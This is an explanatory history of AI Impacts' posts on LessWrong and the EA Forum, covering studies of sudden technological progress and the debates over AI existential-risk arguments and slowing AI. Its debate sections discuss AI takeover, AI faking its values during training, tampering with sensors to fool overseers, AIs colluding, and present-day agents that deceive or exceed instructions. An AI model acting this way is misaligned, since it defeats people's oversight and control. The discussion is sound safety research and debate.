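# AI Impacts Posts on LessWrong and the EA Forum, 2018–2024

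## How AI Impacts reached the forums, and its early posts on sudden progress

AI Impacts is a small nonprofit that researches the future of artificial intelligence. It studies questions such as when machines might match human abilities and how abruptly that might happen, choosing those whose answers bear on decisions people face now. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, and Katja Grace founded it in 2014, according to the EA Forum's *AI Impacts (Organisation)*. By July 2022 it had received more than $450,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, more than $180,000 from Open Philanthropy and $75,000 from Effective Altruism Funds. AI Impacts' staff page *Katja Grace* lists her as co-founder and lead researcher. The team was tiny for most of its history. In December 2022, AI Impacts reported that it had grown from two people to seven that year.

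AI Impacts publishes reference pages, which collect what staff know about a question and are revised as they learn more, and blog posts, which are dated, signed and more personal. One of the oldest reference pages, AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), went up in February 2015 and got its last substantial update in April 2020. In a list of its work for the year, AI Impacts (2020) separated the two formats. The project on sudden progress had one main page, thirteen new supporting pages and one blog post announcing them. Grace has also used the blog to test ideas. She presented *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, her 2022 list of objections to the usual argument for AI risk, as a trial of arguments intended for reference pages. Forum readers mostly saw the blog posts, so they were often replying to a draft or to views as they stood on a particular date.

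### The forums and the accounts

Eliezer Yudkowsky started LessWrong in 2009 as a site for discussing human rationality, and much of the discussion there is now about AI. The EA Forum is a discussion site for effective altruism, a movement of people trying to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. The Alignment Forum, which shares its software and database with LessWrong, is for research on making AI systems do what people intend. Only approved members can post there directly, but their posts also appear on LessWrong, where anyone with an account can comment.

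Readers on all three sites vote on posts and comments, and the resulting score is called karma. Votes from people with high karma count for more, so a score measures approval among established users better than readership. Moderators can curate a post, which means they show it prominently and send it to subscribers. LessWrong also runs an annual review, in which users nominate, review and vote on posts at least a year old. The delay lets readers say whether a post still matters to them.

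AI Impacts' work reached the forums through Grace's own accounts, KatjaGrace on LessWrong and Katja_Grace on the EA Forum, and through an organisational account on each site. The EA Forum's tag page shows thirteen posts from the AI Impacts account between March 2019 and April 2021, including interviews with researchers, short essays by several staff members and a collection of unfinished drafts. The LessWrong account posted at least some of the project's institutional news, including an update on hiring and fundraising on 22 December 2022 that drew 39 points and one comment (LessWrong, 2022). Twenty minutes later Grace posted "Let's think about slowing down AI" under her own name, which became one of the most popular posts of the year.

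Staff also posted from their own accounts. Harlan Stewart posted quarterly newsletters in 2023, and Daniel Kokotajlo announced a workshop in 2021 at which people would write stories about how AI might develop. The account name is weak evidence of who chose to post a text, and sometimes the person who posted it had no part in writing it. Aaron Gertler, an EA Forum moderator, posted a summary of the historical research under his own name in February 2020. Two months later he crossposted Grace's update on it, which appears under the organisation's account. In a note on that copy, AI Impacts explains that Gertler did the crossposting and that he recommended the original because footnotes take substantial effort to transfer.

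Another user shared a linkpost of Grace (2022), *Let's think about slowing down AI*, on the EA Forum, and readers were commenting on it more than thirteen hours before Grace posted her own. The discussion there split across two threads.

The table shows the three AI Impacts posts with the most comments among those with counts available from both forums. The LessWrong figures come from its lists for 2022 and January 2023. The EA Forum figures come from the tag page and the forum's monthly lists for 2022 and January 2023. Each date is the day the comments were counted.

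| Post | LessWrong | EA Forum |
|---|---|---|
| "Let's think about slowing down AI" (December 2022) | 182 comments, 551 karma (6 April 2025) | 9 comments, 334 karma (16 June 2026) |
| "Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case" (October 2022) | 124 comments, 371 karma (6 April 2025) | 23 comments, 287 karma (12 September 2026) |
| "We don't trade with ants" (January 2023) | 109 comments, 269 karma (22 May 2025) | 7 comments, 140 karma (19 July 2025) |

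The third entry, *We don't trade with ants* (2023), is less clearly the project's work than the other two. Grace wrote it for her personal blog, World Spirit Sock Puppet, and AI Impacts republished it. The table includes it because of its numbers and because it appeared on the AI Impacts site. The post responds to a common argument against the hope that advanced AI would trade with people, which is that people do not trade with ants.

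EA Forum readers voted on all three posts in large numbers but commented little, while the debate took place on LessWrong. The earlier linkpost partly explains this gap for the slowing-down post, but the other two posts show it too.

### The 2018 question

The project's first debate began with a short post, *Will AI see sudden progress?* (Grace, 2018), published on the AI Impacts blog on 24 February. Grace asked whether advanced AI would let a small group of people or AI systems take over the world. She wrote that people had argued about this for years and few had changed their minds. She thought a takeover was less likely if AI improved without a sudden jump, so she had begun collecting the reasons people gave for expecting a jump near the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities.

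She did not yet find any of the reasons on her list very compelling. But many people who had thought about the subject gave a substantial probability to a sudden local takeoff, so she inferred that she was "probably missing things". In AI Impacts' LessWrong crosspost, *Will AI See Sudden Progress?*, she asked readers to name any missing argument, say which arguments actually persuaded them, or write up their favourite as a guest post.

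The reasoning itself was on a reference page, AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, and had two steps. AI Impacts first set aside everything specific to AI and asked how often any technology jumps ahead of its trend. Advances worth more than ten years of earlier progress seemed rare. In an unfinished search, staff had verified about five and knew of several other likely ones. They left out cases where a measure rises from zero because these are uninformative. For example, the first scooter of a new brand counts as infinitely many years of progress in the number of those scooters.

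AI Impacts then asked whether AGI might be an exception. One argument that it might be is that humans are closely related to chimpanzees but vastly more successful, so perhaps ability rises sharply somewhere near the human level. AI Impacts answered that evolution selected for short-term physical and social success, and it is unclear whether humans are far ahead of other apes at that. Nobody has seen what happens when a process optimizes directly for the things humans do well. Human success may also owe more to language, which lets groups pool their inventions, than to cleverer individuals.

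Another argument is the intelligence explosion, in which AI systems get good enough to improve AI, each improvement speeds up the next, and growth soon looks like a jump. AI Impacts replied that positive feedback loops are common but very rarely run fast enough, for long enough, to dominate everything else. A third argument is that intelligence may rest on one simple insight, so finding it would deliver most of the progress at once. AI Impacts pointed out that people have discovered many simple things, but few jumps have resulted.

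According to the argument from copying, the world's supply of intelligence might leap overnight, because developing one AGI takes enormous effort but running a million copies takes little. But all software is much easier to copy than to develop. A new audio player can spread to every computer within days without causing a jump, because each copy replaces a player that was only slightly worse. On this view, copying can amplify a jump that has already happened but cannot start one.

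AI Impacts also listed what would change its mind about most of the arguments. For example, a quantitative model showing very fast growth would strengthen the case for an intelligence explosion. AI Impacts had not investigated the claim that AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for learning several board games, was a sudden jump in progress. It said that a jump there, on a measure people had been trying to improve, would make it think other jumps were more likely.

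Several of these replies use the same argument, that if the mechanism in question produced jumps, history would contain many more of them. The argument is reasonable, but it depends heavily on the claim that jumps are rare, which in 2018 was based on about five verified cases and an incomplete search.

Christiano published his own account at the same time, and Grace linked to it as a slightly different take on the same idea. He defined a slow takeoff as one in which the world economy completes a doubling over four years before it first doubles within a single year. Because this definition is based on growth across the whole economy, a jump in one measure of AI performance would not by itself show whether a takeoff was slow or fast. In 2020, AI Impacts published a reference page by Kokotajlo on precedents for such sequences of doublings.

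In LessWrong's review of posts from 2018, which closed in January 2020, one user nominated the post with the comment "Updated me quite strongly towards continuous takeoff (from a position of ignorance)". The next commenter wrote "Seconding Rohin", so the nominator was evidently Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who wrote a widely read newsletter on the field. Another user nominated the post together with one on arguments about fast takeoff, as parts of a single conversation. Shah had no settled view before he read the post, and a clear summary can sway such a reader more easily than a committed opponent, whose mind Grace had complained the debate almost never changed.

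### Counting the jumps

Meanwhile, AI Impacts was trying to find out how rare jumps in progress are. It measures a jump by how many years the same gain would have taken at the earlier rate, minus the years it actually took. *Description vs simulated prediction* (Korzekwa, 2020) gives the example of suspension bridges. Between 1826 and 1929, the record for the longest span rose from 176 to 564 metres, or about 3.8 metres a year. In 1931, the George Washington Bridge in New York beat the record by more than 500 metres. At the old rate, that gain would have taken about 130 years. Subtracting the two years it took leaves a discontinuity of roughly 130 years.

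AI Impacts classed a result of ten to a hundred years as moderate and anything above that as large. It also called a discontinuity robust if the old trend was clear enough that the new point fell outside any plausible continuation of it, so a big jump in noisy or sparse data did not qualify.

In April 2020 Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, announced results for 37 trends (her closing summary and the reference page both count 38). Ten events had produced large, robust discontinuities:

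- the Pyramid of Djoser, in the height of structures
- the steamship *Great Eastern*, in the size of ships
- the first and the second transatlantic telegraph cables, in the speed of a short message
- the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic
- the George Washington Bridge
- the Paris Gun, a German weapon of the First World War, in altitude
- nuclear weapons, in explosive power for a given weight
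- the first intercontinental ballistic missile, in the speed of delivering a weapon across the Atlantic
- a ceramic superconductor found in 1987, in the warmest temperature at which a material conducts without resistance

Five more events were moderate and robust. Another 48 departed from the best-guess trend by at least ten years, but their trends were too unclear to make the departures remarkable.

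These numbers depend on the assumed growth curve and on what is being measured. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of trend if ship sizes were growing exponentially. But an accelerating, hyperbolic curve fits the data on British warships rather better, and reduces the lead to 11 or 13 years. The first telegraph cable was a huge advance for a message of 140 characters, but it took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was better for messages of more than about 1,400 words. Grace expected small errors throughout, but said she would be surprised if corrections added or removed more than three of the ten events.

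She concluded that discontinuities were "more common than I thought previously (though still not that common)". She had been sceptical partly because promising suggestions kept turning out to be smooth. Later suggestions were better, and jumps also turned up in trends where nobody had been looking for them. She decided that the early lack of examples was due more to the search than to the rarity of discontinuities. The newer method also found many unclear cases that people would miss by eye, and she was less sure how much those should count.

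Across the trends, large robust discontinuities occurred at a rate of about 0.1 per cent a year, or one for every thousand years of a trend, but they accounted for about 14 per cent of all the progress made. The annual rate is useful for estimating whether a given field will jump next year. A figure closer to 14 per cent is more relevant to whether a particular milestone, such as human-level AI, will arrive in a jump, and it is far less reassuring. Both figures are probably too high, because AI Impacts picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps. It described its result as a loose upper bound.

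### What readers supplied

Readers supplied part of the evidence. In 2015 AI Impacts offered bounties for examples of discontinuous progress. In the 2020 update, Grace thanked Stephen Jordan, Jesko Zimmermann, Bren Worth, Finan Adamson and others for their examples, and apologised that the project had not yet organised the payments. One suggestion, breech-loading rifles, did not hold up because other guns of the period already fired about as fast. The bounties came three years before the LessWrong post, so these contributions don't show that the 2018 forum discussion improved the data.

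Grace gave the clearest individual credit to Nuño Sempere, a forecasting researcher, thanking him for his own detailed investigation of ship sizes and of the time needed to travel round the world. In May 2020 she added a pointer to his charts comparing the *Great Eastern* with passenger and sailing ships. The EA Forum copy of the update had 69 karma and three comments by September 2026. One reader called it accessible scholarship and wanted a note on why the question mattered to that audience, and another recommended a history of the telegraph, but neither challenged the method.

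Sempere later wrote his own LessWrong post, *A prior for technological discontinuities*, on what probability to assign to a jump before looking at any particular technology. In his replies, Shah objected to the suggestion that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, might have been a discontinuity. He argued that its results came from spending more on a method whose returns researchers could already predict, so any jump would have to be in spending, which can be forecast separately. AI Impacts' measure does not separate jumps in spending from jumps in the returns to spending. Another reader answered that several of the historical jumps had also come from sudden investment, and that a model could be on trend by one measure and far ahead on another that mattered more, such as reasoning or writing code.

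Shah then considered an extreme case, in which a secret government project had spent a trillion dollars on AI when the largest known projects cost about a hundred million. That is ten thousand times as much, but at the rate the computing power used in AI had been growing, it amounted to slightly under four years of progress. By AI Impacts' definition, it would not be even a moderate discontinuity. Under this measure, an enormous leap can be worth only a few years in a field that is already moving very fast. But four years of progress at that pace, arriving at once in one group's hands, could still be the kind of event that Grace's original question was about.

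### What the history implies for AI

Only two of the trends concerned AI, and neither showed a large jump. The ratings of the best chess programs contained no discontinuity of more than ten years between 1984 and 2018. AlexNet, the neural network whose 2012 success in an image-labelling contest helped set off the deep learning boom, was only a few years ahead of the contest's trend, which was just two years old. People who expect gradual progress can cite both results, though Grace noted that two trends are not many.

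The way historical jumps happened gives some support to people who expect one in AI. Early aeroplanes were about as fast as ocean liners but could not fly far enough to compete with them across the Atlantic. Their speed and range improved steadily, and when they could finally make the crossing in 1919, they were roughly four times as fast as the liners, so the record jumped suddenly. An AI system could make a similar jump if it improves smoothly but is useless for some job until it passes a threshold of reliability. Grace remarked that someone watching the trend in rocket speeds could have predicted the jump from the ballistic missile, which followed a similar path.

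She also found that discontinuities tended to come with lasting changes in the rate of progress. Fifteen trends had a sharp change in their rate, and in fourteen of them at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. She called this a quick observation that needed checking. If it holds, a jump in AI would be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards rather than a return to the old trend.

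On balance, the investigation weakens the 2018 case against a jump but does not overturn it. AI Impacts had started from what it called an "extremely low" base rate, and its replies to the arguments about simple insights and feedback loops relied heavily on jumps being rare. The base rate may be as high as 14 per cent of progress, which gives those replies less support. A jump is still unlikely unless AI is special in some way, and the history of ships, bridges and telegraph cables cannot settle whether it is.

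## The debate over "Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case"

A count of past jumps cannot show whether advanced AI would be dangerous once it existed, however suddenly it arrived. Grace took up that question in a post dated 31 August 2022 on the AI Impacts site, which reached the forums in October. She set out what she took to be the usual argument for existential risk from AI in three steps:

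1. Any superhuman AI system that people build is likely to be goal-directed, meaning that it acts to bring about particular outcomes.
2. Those outcomes will probably be about as bad, by human standards, as an empty universe.
3. If most such systems have bad goals, they will take control of the future from humans, either rapidly through overwhelming abilities or gradually by gathering power and resources.

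She then listed gaps in each step, and for many of them she described what the world might look like if the gap mattered. She had not reviewed the literature and acknowledged that someone might already have filled some of them. She guessed that enough of the uncertainties might turn out badly to make existential risk from AI "a reasonable concern", but she did not see how anyone could conclude that it was overwhelmingly likely.

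The moderator who curated the post on LessWrong disagreed with most of its arguments, or thought they left out major points already discussed on the site, but found it very valuable to work through them. Another reader later said the post was still one of the clearest and most comprehensive resources on the case against AI risk, and singled out its treatment of goal-directedness.

### Goals without maximising

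Grace objected that the usual argument may need a stronger kind of goal-directedness than it gives reason to expect. The strictest kind is utility maximisation. A utility maximiser has a rule that scores every possible outcome, and always does whatever it expects to score highest. It has a reason to want control of nearly everything, because almost any resource might help a little. Even goals that look compatible can then conflict. Red cubes would satisfy both someone who wants everything to be red and someone who wants everything to be a cube, but if energy is scarce, the two will compete for it.

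A system can also push towards an outcome without taking every opportunity to bring it about. Grace called such systems pseudo-agents, and she noted that every real goal-directed system is one, since exact utility maximisation takes more computation than any physical system could do. She described a range that starts with a thermostat, followed by a thermostat that also controls the windows. Much further along is a system that keeps the room at 68 degrees by upgrading the house, buying research, influencing the owner's culture and building a mining empire.

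She thought many useful systems might sit near the thermostat end, and called these weak pseudo-agents. One example is a household robot that could keep a house tidy by following a huge number of fixed rules, such as "if body is in hallway, move North". The robot does not search for new ways to tidy, so it would not find strange ones, and nothing in it pushes it to pursue tidiness more consistently.

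Economic pressure is one reason to expect more agentic AI, because buyers want to state an objective and leave the strategy to the machine. But if maximisers do terrible damage whenever their goals are slightly wrong, they should also cause smaller, expensive surprises for their owners, and customers will want less agentic systems. Grace expected the market to favour more agency than is good for society, but not a very high degree of it.

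Another reason comes from coherence arguments, according to which an agent with inconsistent preferences does worse by its own standards and so has a motive to fix them. Grace described an entity whose attempted fix fails. It prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices a problem with oranges and pears and decides to value them equally, but its preferences are still circular. She guessed that such failures are rarer than successes. She objected more broadly that the argument lacks an account of how strong the pressure towards coherence is or how much agency a catastrophe would require.

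One LessWrong commenter agreed that a rule-following robot has no urge to change, but thought that if such systems vary at all, competition will favour the more goal-directed ones. A reply post, *Cruxes in Katja Grace's Counterarguments*, made self-modification the central issue. It argued that an AI that can rewrite itself may make many changes very quickly. A smart AI would not go in circles, so it would stop only when it found nothing more to fix, and by then it would look coherent to people too. Weak pseudo-agents would then be a first generation that soon disappears. The post accepted that things might go differently in a slower world, where pseudo-agents build other pseudo-agents and buyers care about trust and reliability.

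Jenner and Treutlein (2022) published a longer reply, *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, on 19 October 2022. They dropped utility maximisation and called a system goal-directed if it fairly reliably achieves some objective. They argued that the danger then depends on how hard the objective is. An AI can drive a car across town without any dangerous plans. But a system that reliably does something all of humanity currently cannot do must find new ways to do it, and most of those will include steps such as acquiring resources or manipulating people. They expected people to give AIs such hard objectives anyway, either because the results are worth having for their own sake, such as an end to all disease, or because competition makes an objective harder, as when a party wants to win an election against an opponent whose AI is also very good at placing advertisements.

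This answer is stronger than the one from self-modification, since it explains that Grace's tidying robot is safe because tidying is easy. It is less convincing for an AI that only suggests plans. Jenner and Treutlein treated such an AI and the people who carry out its plans as a single goal-directed system, but those people can reject a plan, at least if they understand it.

Events have since tested two of the futures that Grace described. In the first, there is little demand for agents. Customers mostly want systems like GPT or DALL-E, which transform an input in a known way, and systems as agentic as humans are few and make up a small part of the economy. In late 2026 that looks wrong, because the leading developers sell models that take an instruction and work through long tasks on their own, and programmers use them heavily. In the second, AI systems trade stocks, direct traffic or try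 to make Walmart profitable, and they behave like someone doing that job, with no visible desire to remake the world for the job's sake. Today's agents are much closer to this, although they sometimes deceive people or exceed their instructions. Buyers want agents that finish tasks and have shown no sign of wanting maximisers. Jenner and Treutlein's worry concerns objectives harder than most that people now set.

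### Faces and values

Grace's objection to the second step was that an AI's values do not have to match human values perfectly. People's values differ even after long reflection, so a range of values is acceptable. Incentives also keep many people with bad values from behaving badly. The important question is whether training can get an AI's values close enough, and nobody knows how close they need to be.

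Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued that value is fragile, so an AI whose values lacked one component, such as boredom, might fill the future with repeats of a single perfect moment. Grace replied that removing a whole component is a very large error. Human faces are fragile in the same sense, she argued, since a face without a nose looks badly wrong, yet image generators almost never leave out the nose. She showed eight generated faces, not chosen for quality, and all looked normal. A person writing down human values from memory might leave out boredom, just as a child drawing a face might leave out the nose, but a system that learns from large amounts of data makes different mistakes. She made an exception for a system that understands it is in training and fakes the right values, since its real goals could be almost anything.

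The longest thread under the LessWrong post began when a commenter copied over a four-line tweet replying to Grace from Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. On faces, Soares wrote "wake me when the allegedly maximally-facelike image looks human". He explained that an AI may well work out what a face is, but if you ask it for the most face-like thing possible, the result does not look much like a human face. He added that this was one of many objections, and that another was whether anyone could aim an AI at a human concept at all.

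The commenter cfoster0 thought Soares's request was confused. The generators in question had learned to turn random numbers into pictures. Setting all those numbers to zero, where the model's distribution is densest, gives the most typical face, which looks like an ordinary person. cfoster0 posted an example from StyleGAN2-ADA, a face generator. Soares might instead have meant searching for the picture that gets the highest possible score from a classifier, a network that rates how face-like a picture is. That might well produce something monstrous, but cfoster0 asked why it was relevant, since nobody uses these models that way.

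Another commenter, leogao, answered that this second operation is the one that matters for AI risk. A system that optimises the world for some quality will look for the state with the most of that quality, not the most typical state. Similarly, someone trying to write a really good essay does not want the most likely essay, which would literally be a single word, or one word repeated over and over if you correct for length. A concept that works well on typical cases may therefore still fail when a system searches hard for the highest-scoring case.

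DaemonicSigil connected this to how some AI systems learn. Some image generators train against a second network, the discriminator, which judges whether a picture is real. Similarly, reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, often uses an actor that chooses what to do and a critic that rates the choices. If people stop supplying labels, the critic stops learning, and the actor can find behaviour that the critic wrongly rates highly. DaemonicSigil predicted that the picture a discriminator rated most real would look at least as inhuman as the dreamlike images already made from classifiers, but had not tested this.

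Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who comments as TurnTrout, rejected the assumption behind Soares's objection that agents choose plans by looking for whatever most strongly triggers their own concepts. He used his idea of a wonderful relationship as an example. The idea would count in favour of a plan he was considering if the plan matched it, but he was not searching for the partner who would trigger it most strongly, and he would not want to find a plan that exploited its flaws. In his view, an agent's values guide how it acts on the world and are not a score for it to maximise. Another reader had pointed out that a picture designed to excite one person's face-detecting circuitry would probably look horrifying too. If so, human concepts also fail under this kind of search, and people avoid the problem because they do not search that way.

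Ronny Fernandez, who had asked Soares for his view, separately objected to the comparison on the grounds that people recognise faces almost perfectly, and so can tell when a generator has gone wrong, but are much worse at recognising a world that is good by their own values. The training data could include terrible plans that look excellent to people, and a network that learned to reproduce people's judgements would also rate those plans highly.

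Nobody seriously disputed that sampling a typical picture from an image generator gives a normal face, while optimising an image to maximise a classifier's score usually does not. The disagreement was over which process resembles the way a powerful AI would choose its actions, and image generators cannot settle that. Jenner and Treutlein sided with leogao. They argued that a generator imitates faces that already exist, but there are no examples of superhuman performance to imitate. The obvious way to get such performance is to optimise against a learned judge, which is where current systems fail.

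Jenner and Treutlein also made the dispute about small errors more precise. If an AI's scoring rule never differs from the true one by more than ε in any possible state of the world, the state it picks can be worse than the best one by at most 2ε, since it may overrate its choice by ε and underrate the best by ε. Grace is right about errors of that kind. Jenner and Treutlein worried about errors that are tiny in ordinary situations but enormous in a few unusual ones. For example, an AI might tamper with every sensor so that all looks well to the people watching. A rule learned from human approval would score this highly, and a strong optimiser would search for it. Grace's faces are evidence about the average size of errors, which is useful if an AI stays near familiar situations but much less so if it searches far beyond them.

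Turner agreed with Grace that many people conclude too quickly that imperfect values lead to disaster. For three months he had held back a post about why humans with different values do not want to kill each other. He published it after reading hers.

### Power, groups and corporations

Grace doubted that intelligence overwhelms every other advantage, so even an AI with bad goals might fail to take over. Humans owe much of their power to working in groups and passing on what they learn, and a clever AI might still lack money, legal rights and people's trust. She also used chess to test the idea that people differ too little in ability to show how much ability matters. On the Elo scale, which rates players by their results, about 2,000 points separate the best players from the worst, and rough guesses put the gap between amateur play and random moves at 400 to 2,800 points. The range among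 humans is therefore large compared with the range below it.

One reader replied that the chess figures confuse intelligence with practice. Scores on most cognitive tests correlate with chess performance at only about 0.24, so the gap between players may mainly reflect how much they have trained. The reader added that skill in a domain can still be decisive, and expected elected politicians to be vastly better at politics than the average person. Another commenter thought most of Grace's points meant only that the danger would come later. If groups of humans are stronger than individuals, there will eventually be groups of AIs too, and AIs that run their own companies will need only one another's trust. This commenter was also not reassured that nobody had ever destroyed the world, because people with the skill to try do not seem to be trying, which makes their record weak evidence of how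 hard it would be.

Jenner and Treutlein objected that Grace had considered systems only somewhat more capable than the most capable human. They expected people to keep building stronger ones until some system could overpower humanity. A commenter on their post argued that overpowering humanity will also become harder, because people will get better at controlling AI and may have other AIs to help. A modern soldier is far deadlier than any of the 168 Spaniards who began the conquest of the Inca Empire, yet no soldier can take over the world alone, and coups often fail because the plotters cannot trust one another. The commenter thought the central question was whether AIs would collude. One of the two authors conceded that their reply had not dealt with this well, and suggested that disaster could also happen without open rebellion, if people who still own everything on paper slowly lose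 the ability to get what they want.

Readers disagreed most sharply about Grace's comparison with corporations. Corporations do things far beyond any individual's ability, pursue goals that differ from humanity's, and seek power. The three-step argument seems to apply to them, but most people think the harm is manageable, and many are glad corporations exist. So the argument either proves too much or is missing a premise.

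One EA Forum reader found the comparison between corporations and AI terrific, while another thought it the weakest part of the post. The second reader argued that employees often want different things and can refuse to do something objectionable, and that large conspiracies leak, whereas an AI would have no such trouble coordinating with itself. Jenner and Treutlein added that a corporation contains only a small share of humanity and has no clear way to grow more powerful than the rest. A LessWrong reader accepted the comparison but drew the opposite lesson, arguing that because corporations are leading the development of AI, someone who had warned 500 years ago that they would endanger life on Earth might prove to be right.

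These are good reasons to fear AI more than corporations, but relying on them means accepting part of Grace's point. The three steps as she stated them don't include copying, near-perfect coordination, or unlimited growth. If these are added as premises, the case depends on evidence that AI will have them.

### Would the good outcomes last?

Wei Dai, a longtime LessWrong contributor, suggested asking whether each future in which Grace's gaps mattered would be permanently secure against existential catastrophe and, if not, what stood in the way. He thought that listing the obstacles might lead someone to conclude that catastrophe was overwhelmingly likely despite those gaps. His own estimate was 80 per cent.

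His exercise shows a limit of those passages, which mostly describe how things would look at one time. An economy full of harmless pseudo-agents could still contain one developer who builds something worse. But permanent safety is a stricter test than survival requires. A commenter on Jenner and Treutlein's post, which used a similar standard, pointed out that the total risk can stay well below certainty if the risk in each period falls fast enough. For instance, if the risk were 1 per cent a year for a decade and then halved every ten years, the chance of catastrophe over all future time would be about 18 per cent. One of the authors agreed that this was a weakness in their post. Neither side estimated how fast the risk would fall.

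### The argument pages and the survey

Grace had presented the 2022 post as a step towards reference pages on AI risk. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (Grace and Young, 2024), posted on 13 August 2024, summarised the result at that point, a new page on the AI Impacts wiki. Each entry briefly summarises an argument, usually in numbered steps, and then gives selected counterarguments. Most also name people who have discussed the argument favourably.

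The 2022 argument is the first of the ten, where it is called "competent non-aligned agents". Others do not require an AI with hostile goals of its own. People might hand over so many decisions that they lose control, events might move too fast for people to decide what happens, or AI might help people invent other catastrophic technologies. Grace and Young warned that the ten arguments use different reasoning but often describe the same disaster.

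The counterarguments to the first entry repeat Grace's own from 2022: AI's goals may not be bad, competence is only one form of power, and the argument seems to apply to corporations too. The snapshot credits no forum commenters and omits readers' earlier replies, including the point about searching for extreme cases and Wei Dai's question about lasting safety. Some of the newer entries resemble worries from the 2022 threads, especially the gradual loss of control, but Grace and Young traced that one to Paul Christiano and other writers. They still wrote that "we need an explanation" of why corporations are not an existential risk, almost two years after Jenner and Treutlein had offered one. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* disputed that any explanation was necessary. The same commenter was worried about AI but did not think any of the ten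 arguments explained why very well.

Grace and Young also tried the arguments on members of the American public. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, from September 2024, reports four small polls of about 570 people in total, 500 of them in the main one. Participants first estimated how likely very advanced AI was to cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment. They then read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the likelihood again. The eleventh argument was a control claiming only that AI might contribute substantially to making music.

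In the main poll, 20 per cent of people raised their estimates, 15 per cent lowered them and 65 per cent did not change them. The ten real arguments raised the average by about 1.3 percentage points. The average probability of doom was 24 per cent and the median 11 per cent, but people gave much lower starting estimates when they chose from buttons with ranges, including one for less than 1 per cent.

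The control did surprisingly well, ranking third from the bottom at raising estimates but third from the top for being compelling. The arguments that raised estimates most were about familiar human processes getting out of control: people with conflicting values gaining power, dangerous tools, and the speed of change. The competent-agents argument was in a group below these, and expert opinion came last. With eleven arguments and 500 people, only about 45 would have read each one, so the exact order means little. AI Impacts called the poll "small and scrappy" and had not checked it carefully for errors.

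The clearest effect came from the first, much smaller round, in which participants saw counterarguments beneath each argument. Twenty-one people lowered their estimates, seven raised them and twelve did not change them. When Grace and Young removed the counterarguments in later rounds, estimates rose overall. Each round had different participants, so other differences may have contributed, but the change in direction suggests that the layout of an argument page can matter more than which argument is on it. One reader proposed following every counterargument with a response, both on the wiki and in future surveys. The 2022 threads already contained several responses to the counterargument about corporations.

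## The debate over "Let's think about slowing down AI"

People who fear advanced AI can try to make it safe or try to delay it. In December 2022, Grace complained that the AI safety community, or at least the part she knew, worked hard on safety but dismissed delay almost without thought. People there would set out to design a benevolent machine capable of taking over the world, yet they thought it delusional to ask many people not to build a dangerous one. She had no strong view on whether any particular slowdown was wise, though her first guess was "probably". She mostly wanted people to judge the two kinds of plan by more similar standards.

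On its blog, AI Impacts (2022) advertised the post as an answer to "18 or so reasons" for rejecting the idea. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, had recently set out three of them. The first was that a campaign by safety advocates would mostly slow the United States and the more careful companies, letting reckless developers get there first. The second was that coordinating the whole world is extremely hard. The third was that the campaign would betray AI researchers who are friends of the safety community and whose goodwill helps get safety taken seriously inside the companies. Other people had told Grace that a delay would only postpone death by a few years, or that regulators know too little about advanced AI to regulate it well. She also suspected less respectable motives. For example, a delay might deprive people now alive of their chance of a very long life, and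 some people thought of sabotage or terrorism as soon as they heard "slow down AI".

Grace used "slowing down AI" broadly, to cover cutting general AI funding, moving researchers from risky projects to safer ones, and halting a line of work until someone could show that it was safe. Her examples of how to do this included persuading funders, limiting the supply of computing power, publishing fewer useful results, and getting labs to agree in advance on what they would do in particular situations.

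### Restraint, coordination and betrayal

Grace disputed the common assumption that someone will always build a valuable technology. She listed technologies that she guessed were worth a lot of money but that people had held back over safety or ethics, including nuclear power, fracking, genetically modified food, geoengineering and human cloning. The US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a common bacterium, from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Genetic modification of people could make a country more competitive, yet countries have avoided it without any explicit agreement, and China imprisoned a scientist who edited the genes of babies.

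She added that economic incentives can be surprisingly weak even when nobody objects to a technology. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930.

These examples refute the claim that nobody can hold back a valuable technology, but Grace collected only cases where restraint had worked to some degree, so they do not show how often it works. Few of the technologies would have given a single company or country as much as AI developers hope to gain.

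Grace argued that people can coordinate without a world treaty that every party would be tempted to break, which is what she thought others were picturing. The whole world coordinates on not eating sand because almost nobody wants to eat it. Hardly anyone wears Victorian dress in the street, even among people who find it more beautiful than modern clothes, because it would look odd. If advanced AI is likely to kill the people who build it, then avoiding it is like avoiding sand, and much of the coordination could come from spreading accurate information. If fewer people are convinced, stigma might still put researchers off, and governments with similar interests might pass similar laws without consulting one another.

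Grace was most impatient with the charge of betrayal. Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, had warned that a push for regulation would fail and would turn AI researchers against the safety community. Grace replied that this was a prediction of punishment, and that people should call it that instead of calling caution a "defection". She argued that most AI researchers don't want to destroy the world and many take the risk seriously, so a request for caution serves their interests too. She added that the argument applies only to one small group, so if safety advocates can't speak up without losing friends, other people can. Similarly, if the United States would accept limits but fears that China would race ahead, then China is in an excellent position to propose that both slow down.

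Katja Grace thought even a short delay could be worthwhile. One extra year gives the world eight billion person-years, and people would need to use only a tiny part of that time well. Public opinion can also change within weeks, as it did about Covid in February 2020, so a one-year delay might lead to several more years of delay.

### Is it a race?

Grace then used simple games to examine the claim that AI is an arms race. Two players each choose whether to build, and a player who builds uses up 1 unit. In an ordinary arms race, a player who builds alone takes 10 units from the other, for a net gain of 9. If both build, each loses 1 unit. Each player does better by building, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither built.

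Now suppose that if either player builds AI, everything is destroyed. Each player then loses 10, and a builder also loses what it spent on building. Neither player has a reason to build, even if the other is doing so. Someone who thinks misaligned AI means near-certain death therefore cannot justify building it on the grounds that a rival might.

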